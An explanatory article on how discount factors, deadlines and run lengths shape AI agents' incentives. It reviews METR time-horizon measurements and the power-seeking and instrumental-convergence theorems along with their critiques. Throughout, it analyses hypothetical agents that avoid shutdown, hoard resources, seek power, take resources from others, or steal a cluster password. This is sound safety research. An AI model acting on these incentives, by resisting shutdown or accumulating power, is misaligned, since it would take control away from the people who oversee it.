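# Time Horizons, Deadlines and Risk in Long-Running AI Agents

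## What horizons, discounting and deadlines mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues an objective by taking actions, observing the result of each before taking the next. Some agents are small programs that learn to play a game, but many of the newest are language models, the systems behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's behavior depends partly on how far into the future its objective reaches, how long its operator lets it run, and when its task is due. For example, a stockpile that only becomes useful next year has no use to an agent whose objective covers the next hour, but it may be very useful to one whose objective covers decades. AI safety researchers have therefore asked whether developers can make agents safer by shortening or bounding their horizons, and whether tight time limits create other dangers.

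### An agent in a warehouse

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a small warehouse. Most of the terms for describing the agent come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Each morning the agent receives a description of the warehouse's *state*, which includes its stock, cash and waiting orders. It picks an *action*, such as ordering forty boxes of printer paper, cutting a price or doing nothing. By evening the action and the customers have changed the state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that here is the day's profit in dollars. The *policy* is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, and training adjusts it so that the agent collects more reward. Developers usually divide training into bounded periods called *episodes*. Each might be a simulated month, after which the simulator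 restores the warehouse to its starting condition.

This set-up is called a Markov decision process if the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but real agents seldom see that much. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* drops the assumption and lets the policy depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. That is closer to how a language-model agent works, since the model generates each step from a transcript of its run so far.

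Hutter first gives the agent a fixed lifespan of *m* steps. The value of a policy at step *k* is the expected sum of the rewards from that step to the end, r_k + … + r_m, and the optimal policy maximizes this value. The agent weights all rewards within its lifespan equally and ignores any that come later. Suppose the lifespan is 30 days and the agent can spend $500 on shelving that adds $20 to each later day's profit. On day 1 the shelving would return 29 × $20 = $580, so an optimal agent buys it. On day 5 the purchase would only break even. From day 6 it would lose money, so the agent does without the shelving. On day 30 the agent orders nothing for day 31, even if customers are waiting.

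### Discounting

The usual alternative to a cut-off is to shrink later rewards gradually. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The value of a stream of rewards is then

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and one step per day, $100 tomorrow counts as $90 today, $100 in ten days as $35, and $100 in thirty days as about $4. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Several authors call γ the "discount rate", which invites confusion because a high discount rate in economics means that the future counts for little, the opposite of what a high γ means.

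The *effective horizon* of an agent with discount factor γ is 1/(1 − γ) steps. If every step brought a reward of 1, the discounted total would be S = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying S by γ removes the first term, so γS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). The agent therefore gives its whole endless future the same total weight that an agent with a hard cut-off, and without discounting, gives to 1/(1 − γ) steps.

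| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Small changes in γ near 1 therefore change the effective horizon a lot, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a step. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry a little over a third of the total weight, and a large enough reward can matter even when it is far away. At γ = 0.99, a million dollars in 500 days is worth about $6,600 today, which may well exceed the warehouse's daily profit. The horizon also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 reaches more than three months ahead if the agent acts once a day, but less than two hours if it acts once a minute.

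With a constant γ and an endless future, the shelving decision no longer depends on the date. The extra profit is worth 20γ/(1 − γ) dollars, which comes to $180 at γ = 0.9 and $1,980 at γ = 0.99. The first agent never buys and the second buys on any day it gets the chance. (People often discount hyperbolically instead, at a per-step rate that falls with delay, and their preferences can reverse as a date approaches.)

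The formula can also describe a risk of shutdown. An agent might value all rewards equally, however distant, but face a chance of 1 − γ of being permanently switched off after each step. It would receive a reward *t* steps away with probability γ^t, so it would rank its options exactly as a discounting agent does. It would run for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. An observer may not be able to tell from an agent's choices whether it is impatient or expects to be shut down early.

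### Five meanings of "horizon"

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) use "time horizon" to mean the future moment at which someone judges outcomes against an objective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, so a model could have a long time horizon in one sense and a short one in the other.

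Five quantities need separate names. The *objective horizon* is how far into the future outcomes count for the agent, as set by its discount factor or a fixed cut-off. The *training episode* is the stretch over which the training procedure adds up reward. Once the agent is at work, it may face a *deadline*, after which work on the task no longer counts. Its *run length* is the amount of time, or the number of steps or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), it gets before someone stops or resets it. The *capability time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

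The warehouse agent can have a different value for each. Its developers trained it on simulated months. The owner has told it to clear the Christmas stock by Friday and has rented a server for it until June. It can complete bookkeeping jobs that take an accountant five hours. None of these facts shows whether it considers profits in the year after next when it makes choices.

A deadline also limits an agent's plans, however patient the agent is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it incoherent to choose an action that cannot take effect by the deadline. If an order is due on Friday, a supplier who delivers the following Monday cannot help fill it, whatever the discount factor γ. Clearing the Christmas stock has no value after Friday, but the agent may still have reasons to keep cash in the account.

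### Why short training can produce long plans

Training an agent on month-long episodes does not necessarily stop it from considering outcomes more than a month away. Episode length and γ are settings that the training procedure uses to determine which behaviour to reinforce, and the resulting policy need not contain either number.

If the state does not include the date, the agent cannot learn to run down its stock on day 30, because day 30 looks like any other day. The best policy it can learn treats all days alike: it reorders in good time, pays suppliers promptly and keeps a reserve. In a real warehouse, that policy will keep doing this for years. If the agent can see the date, training can reward it for acting differently at the end of the month. But two policies that act the same for thirty days and differ on day 31 still get the same reward, so training does not favor either one.

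Language models can also learn long-term planning from human text. Before any training on rewards, a model has learned to predict a huge body of text that includes business plans, mortgages and five-year strategies, and it can produce similar plans when prompted. Notes and files that persist between sessions let it continue a plan. How often models end up with beyond-episode goals, meaning goals about what happens after the episode that trained them, is an empirical question. An agent can also be more shortsighted than its training encourages, since a γ of 0.999 rewards farsighted policies but a weak learner may never find one.

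A language-model agent has no setting like the discount factor γ in a textbook agent's code. Its developers may have used a discount factor during fine-tuning, but the finished model computes probabilities for the next token and has no explicit parameter for how much it values future rewards. Researchers have to infer that from its choices. In the standard method, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues set out, researchers offer the model options that differ in reward *r* and delay *t*, assume that it picks the option with the larger value of λ(t) × r, and fit the weight λ to its answers. For the textbook agent, λ(t) is γ^t. For a language model, researchers can't assume that λ has this shape, or even that its shape is stable. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the preference shifted from one context to another.

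### How long a task agents can now finish

Horizons, discounting and deadlines would matter less if agents could do only a few minutes' work. METR introduced its measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

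In 2025 METR estimated that leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November 2026. By then models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it was growing about tenfold a year. METR's 2025 paper had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growth of a little over threefold a year.

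These hours measure how hard a task is, not how long an agent spends on it. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The hours are still loosely related to how long an agent runs. METR's typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Long runs are now common because agents that can finish such work are given it. They have to keep track of the work over many steps, often under a cap on time or tokens.

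The pace of growth is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are also estimates.

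A task's difficulty for a machine also doesn't rise evenly with the time a human needs for it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The kind of work matters even more. A METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, written by one of its main authors, gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A horizon measured on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long a job the warehouse agent could handle.

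### Instrumental convergence and power-seeking

The *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2012 that some means raise the chance of success for so many goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. For example, a warehouse agent that maximises profit and one that minimises late deliveries both do better if they have cash in reserve and spare floor space and are not switched off. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more of that ability. This definition does not depend on human drives, which critics such as Yann LeCun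 and Anthony Zador had suggested were being projected onto software in fears of power-hungry machines. Using a formal measure called POWER, the paper traces the tendency to seek power to the structure of the environment.

Three kinds of behaviour connect an agent's horizon with its safety: deferral, resource hoarding and power-seeking. *Deferral* means giving up a reward now, or putting off an action, for something later. If one customer offers $1,000 for a pallet today and another will pay $1,200 in a week, an agent with γ = 0.9 per day values the later sale at $574 and sells today, while an agent with γ = 0.99 values it at $1,118 and waits. *Resource hoarding* means accumulating money, stock, computing time or access beyond what the task needs. *Power-seeking* means choosing actions that increase the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and it includes resisting shutdown.

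In practice the three overlap, and each can look like good management. A warehouse agent that lets $50,000 build up in its account may be saving for a tax bill, or its policy may favour holding cash because cash helps with almost anything. The balance looks the same in both cases, so to tell which it is, an investigator has to vary something, such as the size of the bill or the date the agent's run ends, and see whether the balance changes.

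## What the power-seeking theorems say about farsighted agents

Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the instrumental convergence thesis for a simple class of agents, in a paper that first appeared in 2019 and took its present form in 2021. They fix an environment's states, its actions and the probabilities of moving between states, then ask for how many of the possible reward functions a given action is optimal. If staying switched on is optimal for nearly all of them, someone who knows nothing about the agent's objective has some reason to expect it to stay on. The discount factor γ is a variable in these theorems, so they also show where an agent's horizon affects the answer.

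### Measuring power

The paper's main example is a tiny environment that works like a corridor with a robot in it. The robot can switch itself off for good, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right. Both rooms lock behind it. The left room has two spots, A and B. The robot can stay at A as long as it likes, but after one step at B it has to go back to A. In the right room, it can stay at either of two spots, C and D, or move between them.

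To draw a reward function at random, give each state its own number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A state pays its number on each step the robot spends there, and "off" counts as a state like any other. The power of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal agent collects starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over all the reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. They divide by γ because the remaining rewards start one step later, and multiply by 1 − γ because the weights on an endless stream of rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ). The result is a weighted average reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards.

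A robot that is off receives the same random number at every step, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. At C the robot can settle on the better of two spots. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the POWER of C is 2/3. At A the robot can choose the better of A and B for the next step, which averages 2/3, but on the step after that it is at A either way, which averages 1/2. This pattern repeats, so with discount factor γ the POWER of A is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

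When γ is near 0, POWER at A is 2/3, as high as at C, because only the next step counts. It falls to 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and to 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because the restriction on B limits a patient agent on every second step. A longer horizon therefore doesn't raise POWER at every state. At "Off" and C, POWER doesn't change with γ.

### What "most" means

These values depend on how the rewards are drawn. If "off" is the only state that gives any reward, then "off" has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues deal with this by permuting rewards. For any reward function, they consider every way of assigning the same numbers to the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour going right over going left if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these permutations favour right as favour left. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since it allows a tie. Every permutation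 also counts equally, however unlikely developers are to produce it.

Going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left, because the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand one. Whatever the robot can do with A and B, it can also do with C and D, and it can stay at D as well. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes right better. For example, if A and B each give a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the robot goes left before the swap and right after it. But some reward functions favor right both before and after the swap. Suppose that B gives 1, D gives 0.8, everything else gives 0 and γ is 0.9. The robot goes right, because it can collect D's reward on every step but B's only on every second step. After the swap, D gives 1 and B gives 0.8, and the robot still goes right.

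The general result, Proposition 6.9, holds at every γ from 0 to 1. It gives the direction of the tendency but not its size, so it can't show whether the tendency is stronger at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 there may be no tendency at all. If the rewards are random and independent, the robot enters whichever doorway has the higher reward, and each doorway is equally likely to have it. The proposition also needs a strict symmetry. If the right-hand room were one step further down the corridor, it would no longer contain an exact copy of the left-hand room, because the robot would get everything there a step later. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries hard to satisfy.

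*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a more basic objection to counting permutations. Suppose someone can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make this person a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Similarly, an agent acts on the values it has, and the number of permutations that would make it resist shutdown is little evidence of how easily it could have ended up with one of them.

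Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They accept that some permutations are likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That claim is about how reliably developers can instil objectives, which counting permutations can't settle.

### Agents that maximise average reward

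To cover less tidy environments, Turner and colleagues consider the limit of farsightedness, γ = 1. Undiscounted rewards over an endless future usually have no finite sum, so the agent maximises its average reward per step instead. Events that happen only once, or only during the first thousand steps, don't change that average. Only the states the agent keeps visiting for ever, and the proportion of time it spends in each, affect it. The copy condition then has to hold only for these long-run patterns, and the length of the corridor no longer matters.

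Theorem 6.13 shows that if one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states and shows that an agent that maximises average reward tends not to settle in any given one. A robot can pass through the centre of a room without settling there, but it can't leave "off" once it enters, so for most reward functions the best policy is to avoid "off". In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single frozen "game over" screen, while moving in other directions leaves thousands of long-run patterns open. If random rewards replaced the game's score, the best policy would still usually be to stay alive.

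Both results cover only average reward. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1, though how close depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues left connecting the results on optimal behaviour to discount factors just below 1 for later work.

The theorems also show that a farsighted agent has almost no POWER to gain or lose from a move it can immediately reverse. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. The gap could be as large as 0.5 at γ = 0.5, but it is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A farsighted agent's incentives therefore concentrate on moves it can't reverse, and permanent shutdown is the clearest example.

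Even then, the action that leads to more POWER isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, with γ = 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. POWER is an average, so large gains under a minority of reward functions can outweigh small losses under the rest.

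None of these theorems is about money, computing time or any other stockpile. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Testing this would require a model in which resources can grow. They also say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER also disempowers others.

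Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims, namely that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it until humanity is permanently disempowered. Money would help with nearly any goal, but few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. The theorems support the claim that options and survival are useful and, under their assumptions, that agents would pursue both, but they don't establish the third claim. Turner and colleagues also write that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the theorems and predicts, by extrapolation, that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive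 to take over the world.

### Agents that fall short of optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. Suppose a game of Pac-Man ends when the agent is killed by a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders and a fruit is the best in the other four, so twice as many orders make the agent choose a fruit as make it choose death.

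A decision procedure is *retargetable* if rearranging its settings can redirect its choices, here from death to survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if each setting that leads to death can be rearranged into n settings that lead to survival, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The procedure need not maximise anything. A rule that always chooses death does not qualify, but a rule that picks an ending at random does, as does one that chooses death only when a six-position dial points to 1.

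The power-seeking theorems apply even to an agent with no foresight. At the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, such an agent has five actions available and takes the one with the highest immediate reward. At least four times as many reward functions lead it to one of the other four actions as lead it to "down". The counting argument therefore works even at γ = 0, but there it applies only to the next move. If one of those moves led to death two steps later, the agent would still make the same choice. More reward functions favor survival only when the agent's horizon is long enough to include what it could do later. According to Turner, the tendency to seek power also gets stronger as the power at stake increases.

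Thorstad also complains that the theorems treat future agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem answers part of this complaint because it covers any retargetable procedure, however sophisticated. But they argue only informally, and don't prove, that more capable training methods will be more retargetable.

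### Two models of shutdown

How much the discount factor matters for shutdown depends partly on how often "off" pays. Suppose first that the robot can switch off and collect a single reward X, or go on to a state that pays Y on every step for ever. X and Y are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Going on is worth Y/(1 − γ), so the robot avoids shutdown whenever Y is greater than (1 − γ)X. For a given X, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − γ)X. Since X averages 1/2, the share of reward functions that avoid shutdown is

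1 − (1 − γ)/2 = (1 + γ)/2

That share is 50% at γ = 0, 95% at γ = 0.9 and 99.5% at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon directly raises the share in this model because the robot is comparing a single reward with an endless stream of rewards. The result depends on rewards never being negative. If X and Y range from −1 to 1 instead, the share is 50% at every γ, because an endless stream of negative rewards is as likely as an endless stream of positive ones.

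Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, also let the agent collect the shutdown reward only once. They ask whether the incentive survives training, which presumably rules out many objectives. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

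Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue but can't return to any state it saw in training. Training didn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping them turns one training-compatible goal into another. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for a state the agent can revisit for ever produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, as long as the discounted number of visits to that state is greater than 1. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 80% for four states and 99% for ninety-nine.

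The discount factor determines how many states pass that test. If the agent reaches a state d steps later than it could have shut down, and then never leaves, the discounted number of visits to that state is γ^d/(1 − γ). A state ten steps further away than shutdown passes when γ is above about 0.84, and one a hundred steps further away passes when γ is above about 0.97. As γ rises, more of the distant states pass and the guaranteed share increases.

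Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this requires. The agent must have learned a goal, rewards must be nonnegative, and the new situation must be completely cut off from the training states, which is an extreme case. Training must also pick a goal at random from the compatible set. Thorstad's objection to counting applies here too, although training has at least removed the goals that conflict with the rewarded behaviour. Thorstad also argues that language models are unlikely to misgeneralise so badly because they have absorbed a great deal of human moral judgment. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons, but a chat answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do when someone is about to switch it off.

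Developers may also have trouble applying the result, because the γ in the theorem belongs to the agent's learned goal and may differ from the γ in the training code.

In the model used by Turner and colleagues, "off" gives a reward on every step, like any other state. Suppose the robot can reach n alternatives as quickly as it can switch off, and can stay in any of them forever. The value of each option then contains the same factor, 1/(1 − γ), so the discount factor γ doesn't affect which option is best. If the rewards are drawn at random, the robot avoids shutdown unless "off" has the highest of the n + 1 rewards. It therefore avoids shutdown under a share n/(n + 1) of reward functions.

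The horizon matters again if the alternatives are further away. Suppose the robot has to take k extra unrewarded steps to reach them. It avoids shutdown only if γ^k times the reward for the best alternative is greater than the reward for "off", which is true for a share γ^k × n/(n + 1) of reward functions. As γ approaches 1, this share approaches n/(n + 1).

| γ | "Off" pays once, one alternative | "Off" pays for ever, nine alternatives nearby | "Off" pays for ever, nine alternatives after ten unpaid steps |
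|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.999 | 99.95% | 90% | 89% |

(Shares of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal.)

Impatience makes shutdown much more acceptable in the last column, because it puts the alternatives out of reach, but has no effect in the column before it. A developer who shortens an agent's horizon would therefore need to know what the agent can still reach within that horizon.

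The share n/(n + 1) also depends on how many states the modeller includes. Thorstad exploits this with an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

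Thorstad sees a dilemma for the theorem's defenders. If they accept the result, developers can easily fix the problem by offering agents a Dreamland instead of an off switch. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being off, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents prefer. That reply seems right for an agent with goals in the outside world, such as filling orders, but it means that predictions about shutdown have to start from what the agent values. The objection has less force against the model in which "off" gives a reward only once, because that model needs only one alternative to shutdown, but it assumes from the start that rewards end with shutdown.

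### The same behaviour at a different discount factor

Shortening an agent's horizon changes its behaviour only if its rewards stay the same. Proposition E.30 in Turner and colleagues' paper shows that for any reward function R and discount factor γ, and any other discount factor γ* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reward function R′ that makes exactly the same policies optimal at γ*. The formula is

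R′(s) = V*(s, γ) − γ* × (the highest expected V* at the next step)

where V* is the optimal value under the original reward and discount factor. The new reward pays the agent straight away for reaching a position that is good in the long run.

An agent with γ = 0.99 per day keeps the pallet that sells for $1,000 today or $1,200 in a week, while an agent with γ = 0.9 sells it at once. The formula makes the impatient agent wait by adding a payment for every day it keeps the pallet, rising from about $102 to $108. The sale still pays $1,200. The impatient agent now values waiting at $1,118, the same as the patient agent, so it waits.

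A low discount factor therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will act shortsightedly. Computing R′ exactly requires solving the farsighted problem first, so developers are unlikely to choose it by accident. But they might approximate it by rewarding progress, for example with a grader that scores each step by how well it prepares for later ones.

The proposition implies that if a behaviour is the single best one for some reward function at one γ, then at every other γ strictly between 0 and 1 it is also the single best one for some reward function, though the function may differ. The horizon can still affect how common a behaviour is. For example, the share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal depends on γ when the agent receives the reward for "off" only once.

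### Random goals without discounting

Discounted rewards are a special case, and philosophers have asked whether instrumental convergence holds more generally. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies standard decision theory to agents with randomly chosen desires and finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping current desires and keeping options open. These biases support part of the instrumental convergence thesis, but they can conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow had "no idea" which would be stronger in a particular decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow has also argued that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

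Critics might object that real agents' desires aren't random. Gallow replied by asking which other probability distribution the thesis is supposed to be about. The question is fair, because a claim about what agents would do "by default" needs some account of which goals they are likely to have.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends more of the thesis. The paper uses finite decision trees, in which the agent makes a series of choices, chance determines what happens at some points, and every path ends in a final outcome. The agent values only that outcome, so there are no rewards along the way and nothing to discount. The agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes from the first.

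In the simplest version, the stronger of two positions offers every outcome the weaker one does and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the stronger position. If that position extends the range of outcomes in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, even if getting there carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome. Staying alive is usually the stronger position, because a living agent can normally get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

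Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results are elementary but still informative, because they show that agents may accept losses and take risks to gain power. A more serious limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the theory often can't rank them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only to reach one outcome prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

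The predictions are firmer when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent would find that attractive, unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney thinks convergence on power-seeking may be little help in predicting what agents will do in a world like today's, where even the most powerful have rivals and seeking power is risky. One agent's gain in power also need not reduce another's. If everyone ordering a pizza together would give way to anyone who objected, each of them has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

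An agent with Tarsney's kind of goal has no discount factor to lower, since it values a final outcome equally however many steps lead there. A shorter run can still limit what the agent does, because it can reach fewer positions before the end. If near-absolute power takes years to acquire, stopping the agent after a day could prevent it from gaining that power, unless it can arrange for something else to continue its work.

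## When acquiring, saving or waiting pays

The power-seeking theorems don't model growing stockpiles of resources, so they can't show when an agent should stop gathering resources and start using them. That depends on how long gathering takes, how much it adds, and how much the agent loses by waiting. Small models with specific numbers make this trade-off exact.

### Spending time to gain a resource

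Suppose the warehouse agent ships one truckload a day, and can close the warehouse for c days to install a sorting machine that doubles its output. If only truckloads shipped before a deadline T days away count, it ships T truckloads without the machine and 2(T − c) with it. Installing the machine increases the total if T is greater than 2c, so a ten-day closure is worthwhile only if the deadline is more than 20 days away.

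With a discount factor γ and no deadline, the agent's future output is worth 1/(1 − γ) without the machine and 2γ^c/(1 − γ) with it, because the machine doubles shipments but delays their start by c days. The machine is worth acquiring if γ^c is greater than 1/2. For a ten-day closure, γ has to be above about 0.933.

Both conditions follow from a definition in Hutter (2006), *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. There the effective horizon is the delay beyond which only half of the total weight remains. For an agent with a deadline, that is half the remaining time, and for a discounting agent it is ln 2/ln(1/γ) steps. A doubling pays if it takes less time than this. (The measure gives shorter horizons than 1/(1 − γ) does: at γ = 0.933 it is 10 steps instead of 15.)

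Investments with larger gains are worthwhile over shorter horizons. If the machine multiplied output by ten, a ten-day closure would be worthwhile with a deadline only 12 days away, or with a γ of 0.8. Shortening an agent's horizon therefore removes the incentive for slow, modest investments long before it removes the incentive for quick, large ones. An agent that steals a password to a whole computing cluster might make up the time it spent within minutes.

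The agent may also be able to repeat the investment. If every ten-day closure doubles output again and the deadline is 100 days away, another closure increases the total shipped whenever more than 20 days remain. The agent therefore spends the first 80 days installing machines, then ships 256 truckloads a day for 20 days. It ships 5,120 truckloads in total, compared with 100 if it had never closed. With γ = 0.95 and no deadline, each extra closure raises the value of the plan by about 20%, however many the agent has already planned, so there is no best plan. An agent that always prefers one more closure never ships anything. In practice, output eventually stops doubling, but a patient agent may still spend a long time building capacity before it does any of the work its owner wanted.

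### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves more general results about acquiring resources. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in all of them and can use resources from one region in any other. When it halts, it scores each region's final state and adds up the scores.

A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent put in, plus something extra. The paper's example is building solar panels, which eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let it achieve more elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long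 as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

The paper illustrates this with a toy universe made of bits, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a 0 or a 1, destroying the bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to flip a bit. If it doesn't care about one region and there are enough 0s to flip in the others, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If it does care about the region, it still turns nearly all the 0s there into 1s or burns them, whatever arrangement the region's inhabitants prefer.

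The agent in this model values only the final state, so it is indifferent to delay. Solar panels that take a century to recover the resources used to build them are as good to it as panels that take a week. A deadline would make delay matter. The agent can burn one bit and flip one bit per region at each step, so it takes four steps to flip three 0s in one region with energy from another. If it had to halt after two steps, it could flip only one.

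Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents can't search every possible strategy, and that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes the model awkward for studying self-preservation. Thorstad applies his objections to power-seeking theorems to both this model and the one by Turner and colleagues. The theorems also assume that acquiring the resources is a net gain. An agent in the model trades with people if trade brings in more than force would. How often force would bring in more depends on how powerful the agent is and how well people can resist, and the model doesn't specify either.

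### Saving a stock that grows

Suppose the agent holds a stock that grows by 2% a step and can be cashed in only once. With a discount factor of γ, waiting t steps multiplies the value of cashing in by (1.02γ)^t. At γ = 0.97, each step of waiting loses about 1%, so the agent cashes in at once. At γ = 0.99, each step gains about 1%, so an agent with no deadline always waits another step and never cashes in. The switch comes at γ = 1/1.02, or about 0.980.

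With a deadline at step 100, the agent with γ = 0.99 no longer waits forever. It spends at step 100, when its stock has grown to about 7.2 times its original size. But for the first 99 steps it behaves exactly like the agent that never spends, so a deadline can end endless delay and still reward hoarding until the last step. An earlier deadline limits the size of the hoard, since the stock has grown by only about half by step 20.

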